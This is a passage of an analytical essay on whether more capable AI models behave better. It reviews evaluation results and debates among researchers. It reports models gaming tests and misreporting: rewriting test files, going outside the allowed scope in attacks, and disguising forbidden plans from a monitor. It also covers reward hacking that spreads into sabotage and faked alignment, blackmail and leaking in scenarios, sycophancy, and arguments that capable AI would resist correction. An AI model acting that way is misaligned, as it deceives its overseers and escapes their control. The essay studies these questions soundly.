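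Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated comes closest to measuring its capability, meaning what it could do if it tried. But this works only if Sol would have done about as well in the discarded runs as in the others. If it mostly cheated when it was stuck, it would have failed those runs without cheating, and 71 hours is too high. If it cheated whenever it noticed a chance to, including on tasks it could easily have done, the figure may be about right or even too low. The test results alone can't show which is true, because nobody can observe how Sol would have done in those runs if it had tried to do the task.

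Evaluators who test a system's capability assume that it is trying to do the task. Examiners assume the same about students, and they are usually right because students want to pass and someone is watching them. The assumption failed for Sol, and the estimate of its capability changed by a factor of more than 20. This complicates premise 2, because evaluators need to know something about Sol's motives before they can say how capable it is. People on both sides talk as if they could measure an AI's capability first and then ask whether its motives kept pace.

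The same numbers also give some support to the practical version. Transformer notes that, by METR's usual method, cheating lowered Sol's score to about the level of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Bad motivation made the model appear less capable, and METR noticed. METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was so overt, because that suggests OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious tendencies. But it warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

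### Whether better models cheat less

If motivation improved along with ability, the most capable models should cheat least. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined this in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports on tests where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each task requires hacking but has rules about what the model may attack. An automatic monitor checked the records of the runs for actions outside those rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the test software.

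The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, broke the rules in some runs, and gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1 per cent. AISI found no clear tendency for the rate to rise or fall with capability, and inferred that it depends largely on how each company trains its models. Five models are too few to rule out a moderate trend, but the result doesn't support the idea that more capable models behave better, or that they are bound to behave worse.

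AISI's models were less forthcoming than o3. When asked, they didn't consistently admit to the cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway.

Comparisons between successive models from one company hold more things constant. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports one such comparison, from AISI in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was a simulation with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, and signs that nothing was real may have affected what the model did.

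### Are these just bugs?

Many engineers would see these results as ordinary bugs, the kind that software has always had in unusual conditions and that developers fix. The agents in the early experiments were tiny, researchers deliberately trained the later models on bad data, and the cheating took place in tests that could easily pass for puzzles.

For CoinRun, this reply is right. The agent was a small network with one skill, the coin was in the same place in every training level, and varying its position largely fixed the problem. An engineer could fairly describe the fault as a gap in the training data. The reply is also partly right about the insecure code experiment. GPT-4o was a leading commercial model, so a lack of capability doesn't explain the result, but no company would deliberately fine-tune its assistant to sabotage customers' programs. The experiment is a reason to be careful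 about training data, but it provides little evidence about how often such accidents happen.

The reply is weaker against METR's results. Nobody deliberately trained o3 or Sol to cheat. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to get both products right, and METR had written clear instructions and tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on. METR concedes that a model might treat its tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, particularly when the task already involves hacking, and that the prompt about helping scientists probably still looked contrived to o3. Recognising a test could make a model behave much worse or much better than it does elsewhere. But the artificial setting can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test and later disclosed that the agents' actions in that test were directed at real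 people and organisations.

The models are also no longer weak, and Astra, which went out of bounds more often than Sol, is much the better hacker. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra broke into it in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. Astra still had to form and test hypotheses and build its own tools, in runs that typically took more than 40 hours. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts Astra at the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

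Calling these faults bugs doesn't save the strong version. A bug in a calculator makes it worse at arithmetic, and premise 2 would hold if bad motivation always reduced skill in the same way. But the fault in o3 left its programming skill intact and redirected it. This matters because, as Langosco and colleagues pointed out while studying video games, a system that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal can use everything it knows to reach very bad outcomes, whereas one that has lost its skill can do harm only by accident.

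A better defence is that the results are correct but don't extend to dangerous levels of ability. Cheating works in a test because the test is software that a clever program can exploit. Taking over the world would require factories that produce things and the actual defeat of rivals, which a trick like redefining equality can't achieve. A machine that habitually fakes its results would fail at any long project in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and Sol's 11.3 hours may be a mild example. If that is right, a model has to lose the habit before it can become really powerful, and premise 2 might hold at the highest levels of ability even though it fails at lower ones.

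But these models seem to take shortcuts where they find them and do the work where they don't. Sol did enough honest work to reach a horizon of about 11 hours even with every detected cheat counted against it, and o3 hardly ever cheated on HCAST, where most tasks offered no easy way to cheat. This evidence doesn't suggest that they cheat because they can't do the work. A system like that would stop faking results in a project where only real results counted, because faking them would no longer get it anything. It would become more capable, but its makers would have no more reason than before to think it shared their goals.

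## Does the work that makes AI useful also make it safe?

A model that cheats on tests is commercially defective, because a customer who pays for working code and gets a rewritten test file will want a refund. The practical version of the reduction argument relies on this commercial pressure. It can still hold if capability and good motivation sometimes separate, as they did in o3, provided such faults become visible in time.

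### What customers punish

AI developers have an unusually direct incentive to make their products follow instructions. Carmakers sold cars without airbags for decades because those cars still drove, but an AI assistant that ignores its instructions is almost useless. A firm that lets an AI agent edit its files also pays for the damage when the agent disobeys, so it has good reason to notice and to change suppliers.

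OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, but it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. To make InstructGPT, which it presented in 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers that contractors had written, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the contractors' rankings of the model's answers. People who compared the results preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the untuned GPT-3, so by that measure, training a model to do what people asked improved it more than a hundredfold increase in size did. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT.

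In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. The practical version predicts this, since the developer found the fault before any customer did. But GPT-6 Astra had already gone out of bounds in AISI's simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI still hadn't fixed the problem by the next model, despite strong commercial reasons to do so.

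The incentive is also limited because a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. To use invented figures, suppose a company is worth $500 billion and its product has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would ruin it. The owners' expected loss is $50 million a year, so if removing the risk costs $200 million a year, owners who care only about profit won't do it. If the disaster would also do $50 trillion of damage to everyone else, the expected loss to the world is about $5 billion a year, and removing the risk is well worth the cost. The gap between the owners' loss and the world's is small for everyday faults, because those mostly harm the company's own customers. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for frequent faults that annoy the buyer, and it weakens as the harm becomes rarer and falls on other people.

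Buyers also want results, which isn't quite the same as wanting obedience. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes argues that people often badly want something to happen, such as winning a war or making a lot of money, and that some of them will conclude that the best way to get it is to build an AI that badly wants it too. The buyer would at first get what he asked for, but if the AI is capable enough and this desire is stronger than its habits of obedience, Byrnes expects it to escape human control for good.

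### The case for easy control

Byrnes was answering an essay in which Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Their main reason is that developers have far better tools for shaping an AI than anyone has for shaping a person. Parents can only set an example and reward or punish a child, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers can read every weight in a neural network and calculate how changing it would affect the network's behaviour. They can also run the same test thousands of times, resetting the AI's memory after each run so that it never learns what they are looking for.

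They don't count jailbreaks, the tricks users use to get a model to break its rules, as evidence against this. They see a jailbreak as another way of controlling an AI, which shows only that the user's control has overridden the developer's. That is a fair point about accidental takeover, but it doesn't address the risk that users will deliberately misuse the model.

Pope and Belrose also claim that training would tend to remove even a secret plan to kill people, because the plan takes up machinery that could be doing something useful. Training changes each weight *w* by −η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small step size. If using some of the plan's machinery for the task would lower the loss, the derivative isn't zero, even if the AI never acts on the plan during training and the plan has no effect on its answers. Training will then gradually dismantle the plan. This argument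 has some force, but how much depends on how much machinery the plan needs and how much the network has to spare, and nobody has measured either for a plan of this kind.

Precise control of the weights also strengthens whatever the score happens to reward, which, if METR is right, included o3's cheating.

Byrnes accepts that developers can see and adjust all the weights, but he doesn't think this tells them much about why a model does what it does. Designers can probably find out quite soon why an aeroplane reliably pitches to the left in thin air, but it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation for why a language model reliably answers "apple" where one might expect "banana". *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also points to the huge gap between having the weights and understanding them, and raises the concern that such understanding may help people build stronger AI before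 it helps them align it.

He thinks the comparison with children gives parents too much credit. People are mostly kind, he argues, because evolution gave them drives to fit in and to imitate those they admire, and parents deserve no more credit for this than for a child's four-chambered heart. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would fill hundreds of lines of code, which nobody yet knows how to write. If he is right, success with children is poor evidence about a network that starts without those drives. A language model does start with something, since it has learned to imitate people who had them, but imitating what kind people write may or may not produce anything like kindness.

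Byrnes's main objection concerns the kind of AI that Pope and Belrose have in mind. He expects the most powerful systems to work more like brains, so they would keep changing their own weights as they think. A test result would then go out of date as soon as the AI learned something new, because the AI would have changed slightly since the test. People can also keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, so the argument about dismantled plans fails for at least one kind of learning system. He suspects this is because the brain adjusts desires with a cruder method than the one used on language models.

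Belrose has answered that developers can let an AI keep learning during their experiments and watch what happens. She grants that this sort of learning is less stable, but says that the instability damages capability too, so a pessimist has to explain why alignment would suffer much more, and without anyone noticing. Her demand is reasonable, and it sums up the practical version of the argument, which is that whatever spoils an AI's motives should also spoil its work enough for someone to see. The cases of o3 and Sol support only part of this, because their cheating left their skill intact but METR did see it.

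Byrnes finds many of the optimistic claims plausible for AI trained like the language models of 2023, and he finds the pessimists' stories plausible too. Today's leading models are still language models, but their developers rely much more on reinforcement learning with automatic checks than they did in 2023. The 2023 essay therefore describes today's models less well than it described GPT-4, even if no one ever builds Byrnes's brain-like machine.

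### Ten faults and a machine to fix them

Pope and Belrose also predicted that controllable AI would help people control the AI that comes after it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this idea its first substantial test. They chose ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which is the habit of agreeing with users against the facts. For each fault, they took a small released model that showed it and set five AI agents to work on a cure. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. (Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic, one as an employee and one through its fellowship programme.)

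Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and had about half an hour on one graphics processor to try it. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks that measured the fault. The agent then read the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. It couldn't train the faulty model to copy its own good behaviour or that of any stronger model. Most methods trained the faulty model on that model's own outputs, sorted or relabelled by simple rules.

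The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If *s*₀ is the model's original score on a benchmark and *s* is its score after training, the share is

(*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀),

so a model that rises from 0.5 to 0.7 has closed 40 per cent of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closes 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third has an ordinary average of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing the fault in one kind of question and leaving it everywhere else. A method also failed, however safe it made the model, if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, its mathematics or its ability to follow instructions.

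For each of the ten faults, the agents found a method that worked. Models treated with the top method for each fault also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations where an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, the treated models did better in almost every comparison.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also proposed fixes for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best methods beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. As Chen and colleagues say, the comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and because each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent's time cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid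 the human experts $150 an hour.

In a further experiment, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had been through only the first part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had assembled some 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent. The version that Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The gap understates the difference between the two versions, because Sonnet was working to raise the score on that particular audit, which covered only the ten faults. But a weaker model did improve a slightly stronger one, as Pope and Belrose's prediction requires.

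This is good evidence that many alignment faults are ordinary engineering problems, but weaker evidence that making AI useful also fixes them. Companies had released these small models with the faults in them, and the agents reduced the faults by targeting them directly, using benchmarks built for the purpose. Safety and usefulness also conflicted. On three of the seven faults where people competed, no human proposal improved the score without failing the capability check.

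"Mitigate" is the right word, because in repeated trials on sycophancy the full set-up closed about a quarter to a third of the gap. The researchers caution that fixing one fault can make another worse. They didn't test whether the fixes would survive extended reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers usually make a model more capable.

The automated researchers had a motivation problem too. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating ended up in the reported results. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection.

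### Which safety scores rise with capability

If useful AI is safe AI, better models should score higher on safety tests even when no one is trying to improve those scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this across dozens of models in *Safetywashing*, whose title means presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a single capability score, based on its results on a dozen benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To calculate it, they put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most from model to model. For chat models, this score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results, so it is reasonable to speak of general capability, at least for the models of 2024.

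They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The measure, Spearman's correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order except that the first and second have changed places, and so have the fourth and fifth, then Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 0.8, or 80 per cent. Identical rankings give 100 per cent and reversed ones give −100 per cent. For comparison, two capability benchmarks agreed with each other at 67.5 per cent on average.

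| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
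| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined closely tracked general capability. For the properties near the top of the table, the practical version is right that the work that makes AI useful also makes it safe. "Alignment" and "truthfulness", as the usual benchmarks measured them, were nearly indistinguishable from capability, which weakens its opponents' appeals to both. The truthfulness benchmarks mostly measured whether a model got the answer right. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave such problems to the companies, which will solve them anyway by building better models, and to work on problems that get worse or stay the same as models improve.

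The results at the bottom of the table count against the practical version. More capable models unsurprisingly knew more that would help someone make a weapon, and they were also more sycophantic. Preference training can't fully explain the sycophancy, because models that had only been pretrained showed almost the same trend. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on benchmarks of moral behaviour may not. Bensinger's distinction between a genie that knows and a genie that cares predicts the same pattern.

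A badly chosen measure can hide the difference. The Brier score is a common way to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a lower score is better. If a model gives every answer with confidence *c* and is right with frequency *p*, its score is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). A model with 80 per cent confidence that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A weaker model with 60 per cent confidence that is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second model's score is much worse, even though its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores on one large test had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of just 20.1 per cent.

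Correlations like these describe only the models that existed at the time, so they can't show what would happen if a company trained harder for safety. They also go out of date, though later work has found the same main contrast in newer models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separated honesty from accuracy by recording a model's answer in neutral conditions and then pressuring it to say something else. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3 per cent) but less honest (−59.9 per cent). No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases.

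Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for agents using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The official R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. A program that labels every record unsafe gets an official score of 0.69, higher than the scores of five real models.

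Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives a model harmful jobs and measures how much of each job it completes. Of the 18 models that took all the main tests, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score, though it was one of the least capable. It also labelled 96 per cent of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish between a model that refuses and one that tries and fails, so some of that safety may be the kind described in the original dilemma, where the machine is harmless because it can't do much, and would be lost as the model improved.

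Wang and colleagues also tested models in invented stories where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Models with more knowledge were better at useful tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but less likely to refrain from blackmail and leaking (−0.44). The samples are small, which can mislead. In the same study, an apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks was strong with seven models but disappeared with eighteen.

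### When customers like the fault

Sycophancy is a hard case for premise 4 because people enjoy it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon found it praising terrible ideas and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and partly blamed a new training signal that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A small preference among users can have a large effect on a trained model. Developers usually reward a model for high scores while penalising it for drifting too far from where it started. The best strategy is then to give each response a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(*r*/β), where π₀ is its original probability, *r* is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a flattering answer and a candid one begin equally likely, and that users approve of them 62 and 60 per cent of the time. If the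 reward is the approval rate and β is 0.005, the flattering answer becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the candid one, and the model gives it 98 per cent of the time. The approval rates and β are invented, but the formula is standard.

The episode partly supports the practical version, because the public complained and the company fixed the fault within a week. But people complained because the flattery was ridiculous. Milder flattery might have pleased customers and stayed in the product. Premise 4 can be true even if customers keep wanting something that is bad for them.

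Ren and colleagues record a related complaint that the industry has reduced human values to preferences about business tasks, such as writing code and summarising documents, so that "alignment" now means business alignment. They list it among informal arguments, from all sides, that they distrust, but their own figures give it some support. Scores on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 62.1 per cent with capability. Voters were, reasonably, rewarding competence to a large extent, but their votes are little evidence of how a model would behave if it had something to gain by deceiving them.

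### A defect that spreads

Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that reward hacking, which the practical version treats as one more defect to fix when customers complain, can bring other faults with it. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's production training where those cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, as expected. Around the same point in training, it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research and pretending to share its developers' aims.

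The researchers had planted the knowledge of the cheats, so the study doesn't show how often this happens by accident. But it is closer to ordinary development than the experiments with insecure code, because the tasks were real and the damage came from a defect that companies already struggle with.

Their first remedy was the usual one, training the model to behave well in conversation. This worked in conversation, but some of the misconduct remained when the model worked as an agent, so a company that tested only conversations would miss it. Other remedies did better. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did more varied safety training. The oddest was to tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. It kept cheating, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

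That result resembles the one with insecure code, where models that wrote the same bad code for a security class didn't become malicious. In both cases the skill and the act stayed much the same, and the difference was whether the act counted as a betrayal. A customer can't see that difference in the product, because the test file has been rewritten either way.

The study gives some support to the practical version. A company would close loopholes in programming tests for commercial reasons alone, and here that would also have prevented sabotage. But a company that let the cheating continue because customers rarely noticed would be taking a larger risk than it knew. The easiest of the successful remedies has no commercial purpose, because the customer still gets a model that cheats, so a company would think of it only if someone there were looking for the wider misconduct.

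### Would capability come first?

In 2013, Bensinger argued that a capable AI could have the wrong motives. He also gave three reasons to expect that AI would become capable before anyone knew how to make it safe, and these can now be tested against the record since then.

One was inertia, since far more people were working on making AI capable than on making it friendly, and he doubted they would all switch at some point. He was right, but he didn't foresee how much capability work would become work on motivation. The industry adopted InstructGPT's method because it sold. If Chen and colleagues' results hold up, the number of people may also matter less, since a company can buy an hour of research by AI agents for $4. It can also spend that money on agents that make its models more capable, and market demand will influence which it chooses.

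Bensinger also argued that short-sighted people would be keener to build intelligence than friendliness, because intelligence helps with almost any goal and friendliness with hardly any. This has turned out to be mostly wrong for obedience. A model that does as it is told is useful to nearly everybody, and developers have put great effort into making one. But Bensinger was talking about something more demanding than obedience, and his argument still holds for the parts of safety that no buyer asks for. Refusals that protect third parties annoy the customer who wanted the forbidden thing, and users may vote for flattery over candour that protects them from their own bad ideas.

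His last reason was that a machine gets feedback on engineering that it doesn't get on friendliness. If it is bad at engineering, real-world results expose its mistakes, and each small improvement helps. He thought friendliness was all-or-nothing, so small steps toward it would not be rewarded in the same way. He wrote that a half-good machine that edited its own morals was at least as likely to become 40 per cent good as 60 per cent good.

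Chen and colleagues' agents made progress on all ten faults, improving half-good models somewhat in small steps. This is strong evidence against the all-or-nothing view, at least for models that other people are still training. But the progress depended on people who knew about each fault, wrote several tests for it and kept one hidden. When the agents worked with a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. GPT-4o became more flattering when the feedback came from users instead, and o3 seems to have become more prone to cheating when it came from automatic checks.

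Chen and colleagues are closer to Bensinger on this point than their results might suggest. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour. But Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder faults to appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so testing a single fix could take many long runs. Progress on alignment might then continue but fall behind capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain".

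## Can trial and error work when a failure cannot be undone?

Even slow feedback is useful to people who survive their mistakes. Engineers have made most dangerous machines safe by building one, finding out how it failed and building a better one. Yudkowsky writes in his MIRI essay that, given a hundred years and unlimited retries, ordinary human science and engineering could overcome every difficulty he describes with AI. This concedes a good deal to the reduction argument, because it treats getting an AI to behave as ordinary engineering. He objects that the retries will run out before the engineers have finished.

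### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's "first critical try" is the first time anyone runs an AI capable enough to kill everybody if its motives are wrong. His argument combines four claims.

There has to be a level of capability at which a failure cannot be undone. His examples include an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks, and an AI that can manipulate the people it talks to as though they were machinery. Pinker, who compared a machine without human helpers to a brain in a vat, would deny that intelligence alone can bring a machine to that level.

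Somebody also has to go past that level. A cautious company could stop short of it, but Yudkowsky expects its competitors to reach it soon afterwards and keep going.

Almost by definition, nobody could then learn from a mistake past that level, because nobody would be left. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from this. He expects that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, they would find out within a century which ideas work.

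Finally, the argument holds only if lessons from weaker machines don't carry over to stronger ones. If they did, the first critical try would be no more alarming than the first passenger flight of a thoroughly tested aircraft. Developers can't train an AI on mistakes that would kill them, so they have to train it where mistakes are harmless and hope it behaves just as well where they aren't. Yudkowsky considers the move from safe to dangerous settings a very large step. A much more capable system has options that the weaker one lacked, and a fault that an early patch suppressed may return. Some situations, such as having a real chance to overpower the programmers, may never come up in a safe test.

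He roughly estimates how much developers would miss. One problem he expects with superintelligence is that it will deliberately look better behaved than it is. If we know nothing about the order in which such problems appear as AI improves, we might guess that this one comes somewhere in the middle, so about half of the others will appear later. Models have since been caught deceiving their testers, so by this reasoning about half the problems are still to come. But the estimate is only a guess about the order. Testers also found the deception in models too weak to do much harm with it, which is when an engineer would want to find it.

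Developers can also provoke a problem early, as researchers did when they trained models on insecure code. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps if developers foresee the right problems, reproduce them in the right form and find fixes that still work on the real problems. He thinks those conditions sound hard to meet.

MIRI's *The Problem* adds that people could lose the chance to try again while everyone is still alive. An AI pursuing a goal will treat an attempt to change that goal as an obstacle, so a sufficiently capable one would resist correction. The first systems to try deceiving people will do it badly, and MIRI worries that observers will conclude from this that deception isn't a threat.

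A defender of the practical version can accept everything here except the claim that lessons don't carry over. Lessons may carry over to some degree, and the evidence on how much they do is mixed.

### A steam carriage without brakes

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard it might be to align superintelligent AI, with the steam engine near the easy end. His colleague Evan Hubinger has said that if developers only have to train away faults that are easy to detect in a model's behaviour, alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine, and he doesn't expect them to fail in that case. An essay replying to Hubinger, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, predicts in the rest of its title that people would probably die anyway.

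The essay's example comes from the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery patented the first commercial steam pump in 1698. In 1769, after four years of work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot produced the first steam-powered vehicle. He left out brakes, which no pump had needed, and according to one story he drove it into a wall. The reader has to imagine getting Cugnot's job in 1765, with seventy years of experience with pumps to draw on, knowing that any serious mistake will be fatal.

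Two stories then show how an easy problem could kill everyone. In the first, a company aligns a model that is nearly powerful enough to be dangerous. The company learns to detect when the model is faking good behaviour, fixes the faults it finds, and scales up. The same methods fail on the new model. A little tinkering would fix them, but the new model passes the tests that caught the old one, and nobody gets the chance. In the second, the company knows how to do the job properly but skips it because a competitor is close behind or because its chief executive wants power. Like Byrnes's point about competition between developers, the second story is aimed at premise 4 and doesn't depend on any technical difficulty.

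The need for brakes is a good example of a problem that appears only when a machine can do something new. But carters had slowed wagons with chains and drag shoes for centuries, and Cugnot could have used the same idea. AI developers can also learn from other fields. Banks, for example, have long limited what a dishonest clerk can steal.

Readers of the essay raised a more serious objection. One pointed out that if current methods work, a superintelligence will probably be a bigger version of its predecessor, and developers will have trained many smaller ones first. A catastrophic new problem could appear at the next step, but calling that likely requires a reason to expect it at this step when it didn't appear at the last few. The essay's reason is that people can't understand how something that can out-think them will think. That seems too strong, because a weak chess player who can't predict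 a chess program's next move still knows that it will be trying to win.

Another reader thought the title was misleading because Olah's graph was about the total effort the problem would take. Building a steam engine without a single failure would take far more effort than building one the way people did, so it belongs further along the graph. The disagreement is partly about words, but it shows that two engineering problems of the same kind can differ in difficulty, depending on how many attempts the engineers get.

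### Jets and electric motors

LeCun has argued that nobody could have worked out how to make long-haul jets safe before there was a turbojet engine to work on. His comparison with jets relies on having many attempts.

The history of jets supports him, though it is grimmer than the comparison suggests. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized its cabin until the metal failed from fatigue. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue before the crashes, and it had lasted more than ten times as long as the cabins that failed. But an earlier test at unusually high pressure had strengthened that section. Later airliners were safer because engineers were still alive and could study the wreckage.

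The comparison with aircraft holds if, as LeCun expects, AI starts out weak and improves gradually, so that no early failure is much worse than a plane crash. Yudkowsky argues that it stops holding at some point, and we can't tell from the record of aircraft whether he is right.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for expecting gradual change. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which transformed the world slowly. Narayanan's keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) divides the process into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and a slow reorganisation of work. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators, which gained them little. It took about forty years to learn to rearrange the whole factory, and then to retrain workers and change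 labour law accordingly. Narayanan thinks this reorganisation has barely begun for AI.

The essay applies similar reasoning to accidents. Organisations won't let an AI make important decisions until it has done well at unimportant ones, and a machine that takes instructions too literally will fail long before it is given anything important to do. This is the practical version of the reduction argument, and it relies on deployers being cautious as well as developers. Narayanan's team has some evidence that deployers have reason to be cautious. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically, while their reliability (measured by such things as whether they give the same result twice and whether their failures are recoverable) rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan says that for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose,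 being automated, and working where the stakes are high.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the 2025 essay, Narayanan sums up the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". His case for that rests on resilience as well as slow adoption. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a follow-up to the essay, separates the argument about jobs, which is based on how slowly technologies spread, from the argument about misuse, which is based on resilience. Resilience means spreading defences throughout society instead of relying on one chokepoint, such as keeping the technology away from dangerous people. The follow-up acknowledges that many readers accept the economics but reject the views on safety.

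*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the step from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with earlier technologies", because the impacts may be gradual only at first. Narayanan allows for this by saying that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, though he expects the outside world to slow down even self-improving AI. A new drug, for example, needs clinical trials that can take ten or fifteen years. Such delays are a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would cure cancer overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could do harm overnight, because an attacker doesn't have to run a trial.

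Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from AI that nobody has adopted yet. A model that its developer is still testing hasn't gone past the first of Narayanan's stages, and the first critical try could happen during that testing.

### The price of a reliable machine

Some arithmetic shows how good a machine has to be if no failure is tolerable. Let *p* be the chance that one use of a system ends in failure, and let *n* be the number of uses. If the uses are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is

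1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a failure rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand uses is about 63 per cent. To keep that chance to 1 per cent, the failure rate has to be about one in 100,000.

Showing that a system is that reliable takes many trials. If its failure rate is *p*, it will get through *N* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than *p* once this probability falls to 5 per cent, which takes roughly 3/*p* trials without a failure.

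| Failure rate per use | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 300,000 |

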